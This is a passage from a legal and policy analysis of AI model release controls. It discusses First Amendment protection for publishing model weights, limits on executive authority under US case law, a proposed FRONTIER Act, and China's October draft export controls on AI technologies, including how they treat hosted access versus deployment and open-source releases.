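It is less clear whether publishing a model is also speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the source code of encryption software was protected expression and that the export-licensing rules for it were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. Nobody can read billions of model weights the way programmers read source code to exchange ideas. A developer that publishes weights for researchers to study would still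 have a better claim to protection than one that sells access to a hosted model. The First Amendment might therefore give the most protection to publishing weights, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly and to go to court itself for a prompt ruling. If courts treated a model as speech, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days with almost no court review would probably fail that test.

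The government also needs a legal basis for its orders. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress before an agency could claim a new power of great economic and political importance. A court could apply that reasoning to export rules extended to cover a chatbot. However, the export-control law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual process of court review, so a challenger might struggle to get a court to consider the argument. The FRONTIER Act would give the department clear authority but would not resolve the free-speech objection.

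### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

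Under the Chinese draft, a company in Beijing could let a bank in Brazil send requests to its model without an export licence, but it might need one to install the same model in a data centre in São Paulo. The draft would protect the technology from copying better than it would prevent misuse, since a criminal could still use the model through an app. The American order in June did almost the opposite by cutting off people who used a model on Anthropic's servers.

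The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not apply to the published weights of GLM-5.3. New open-source exports of listed technologies would go through simplified licensing, which could let officials delay a dangerous release before anyone downloaded it. Licensing could also slow exports of Chinese open-weight models that businesses abroad rely on. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.
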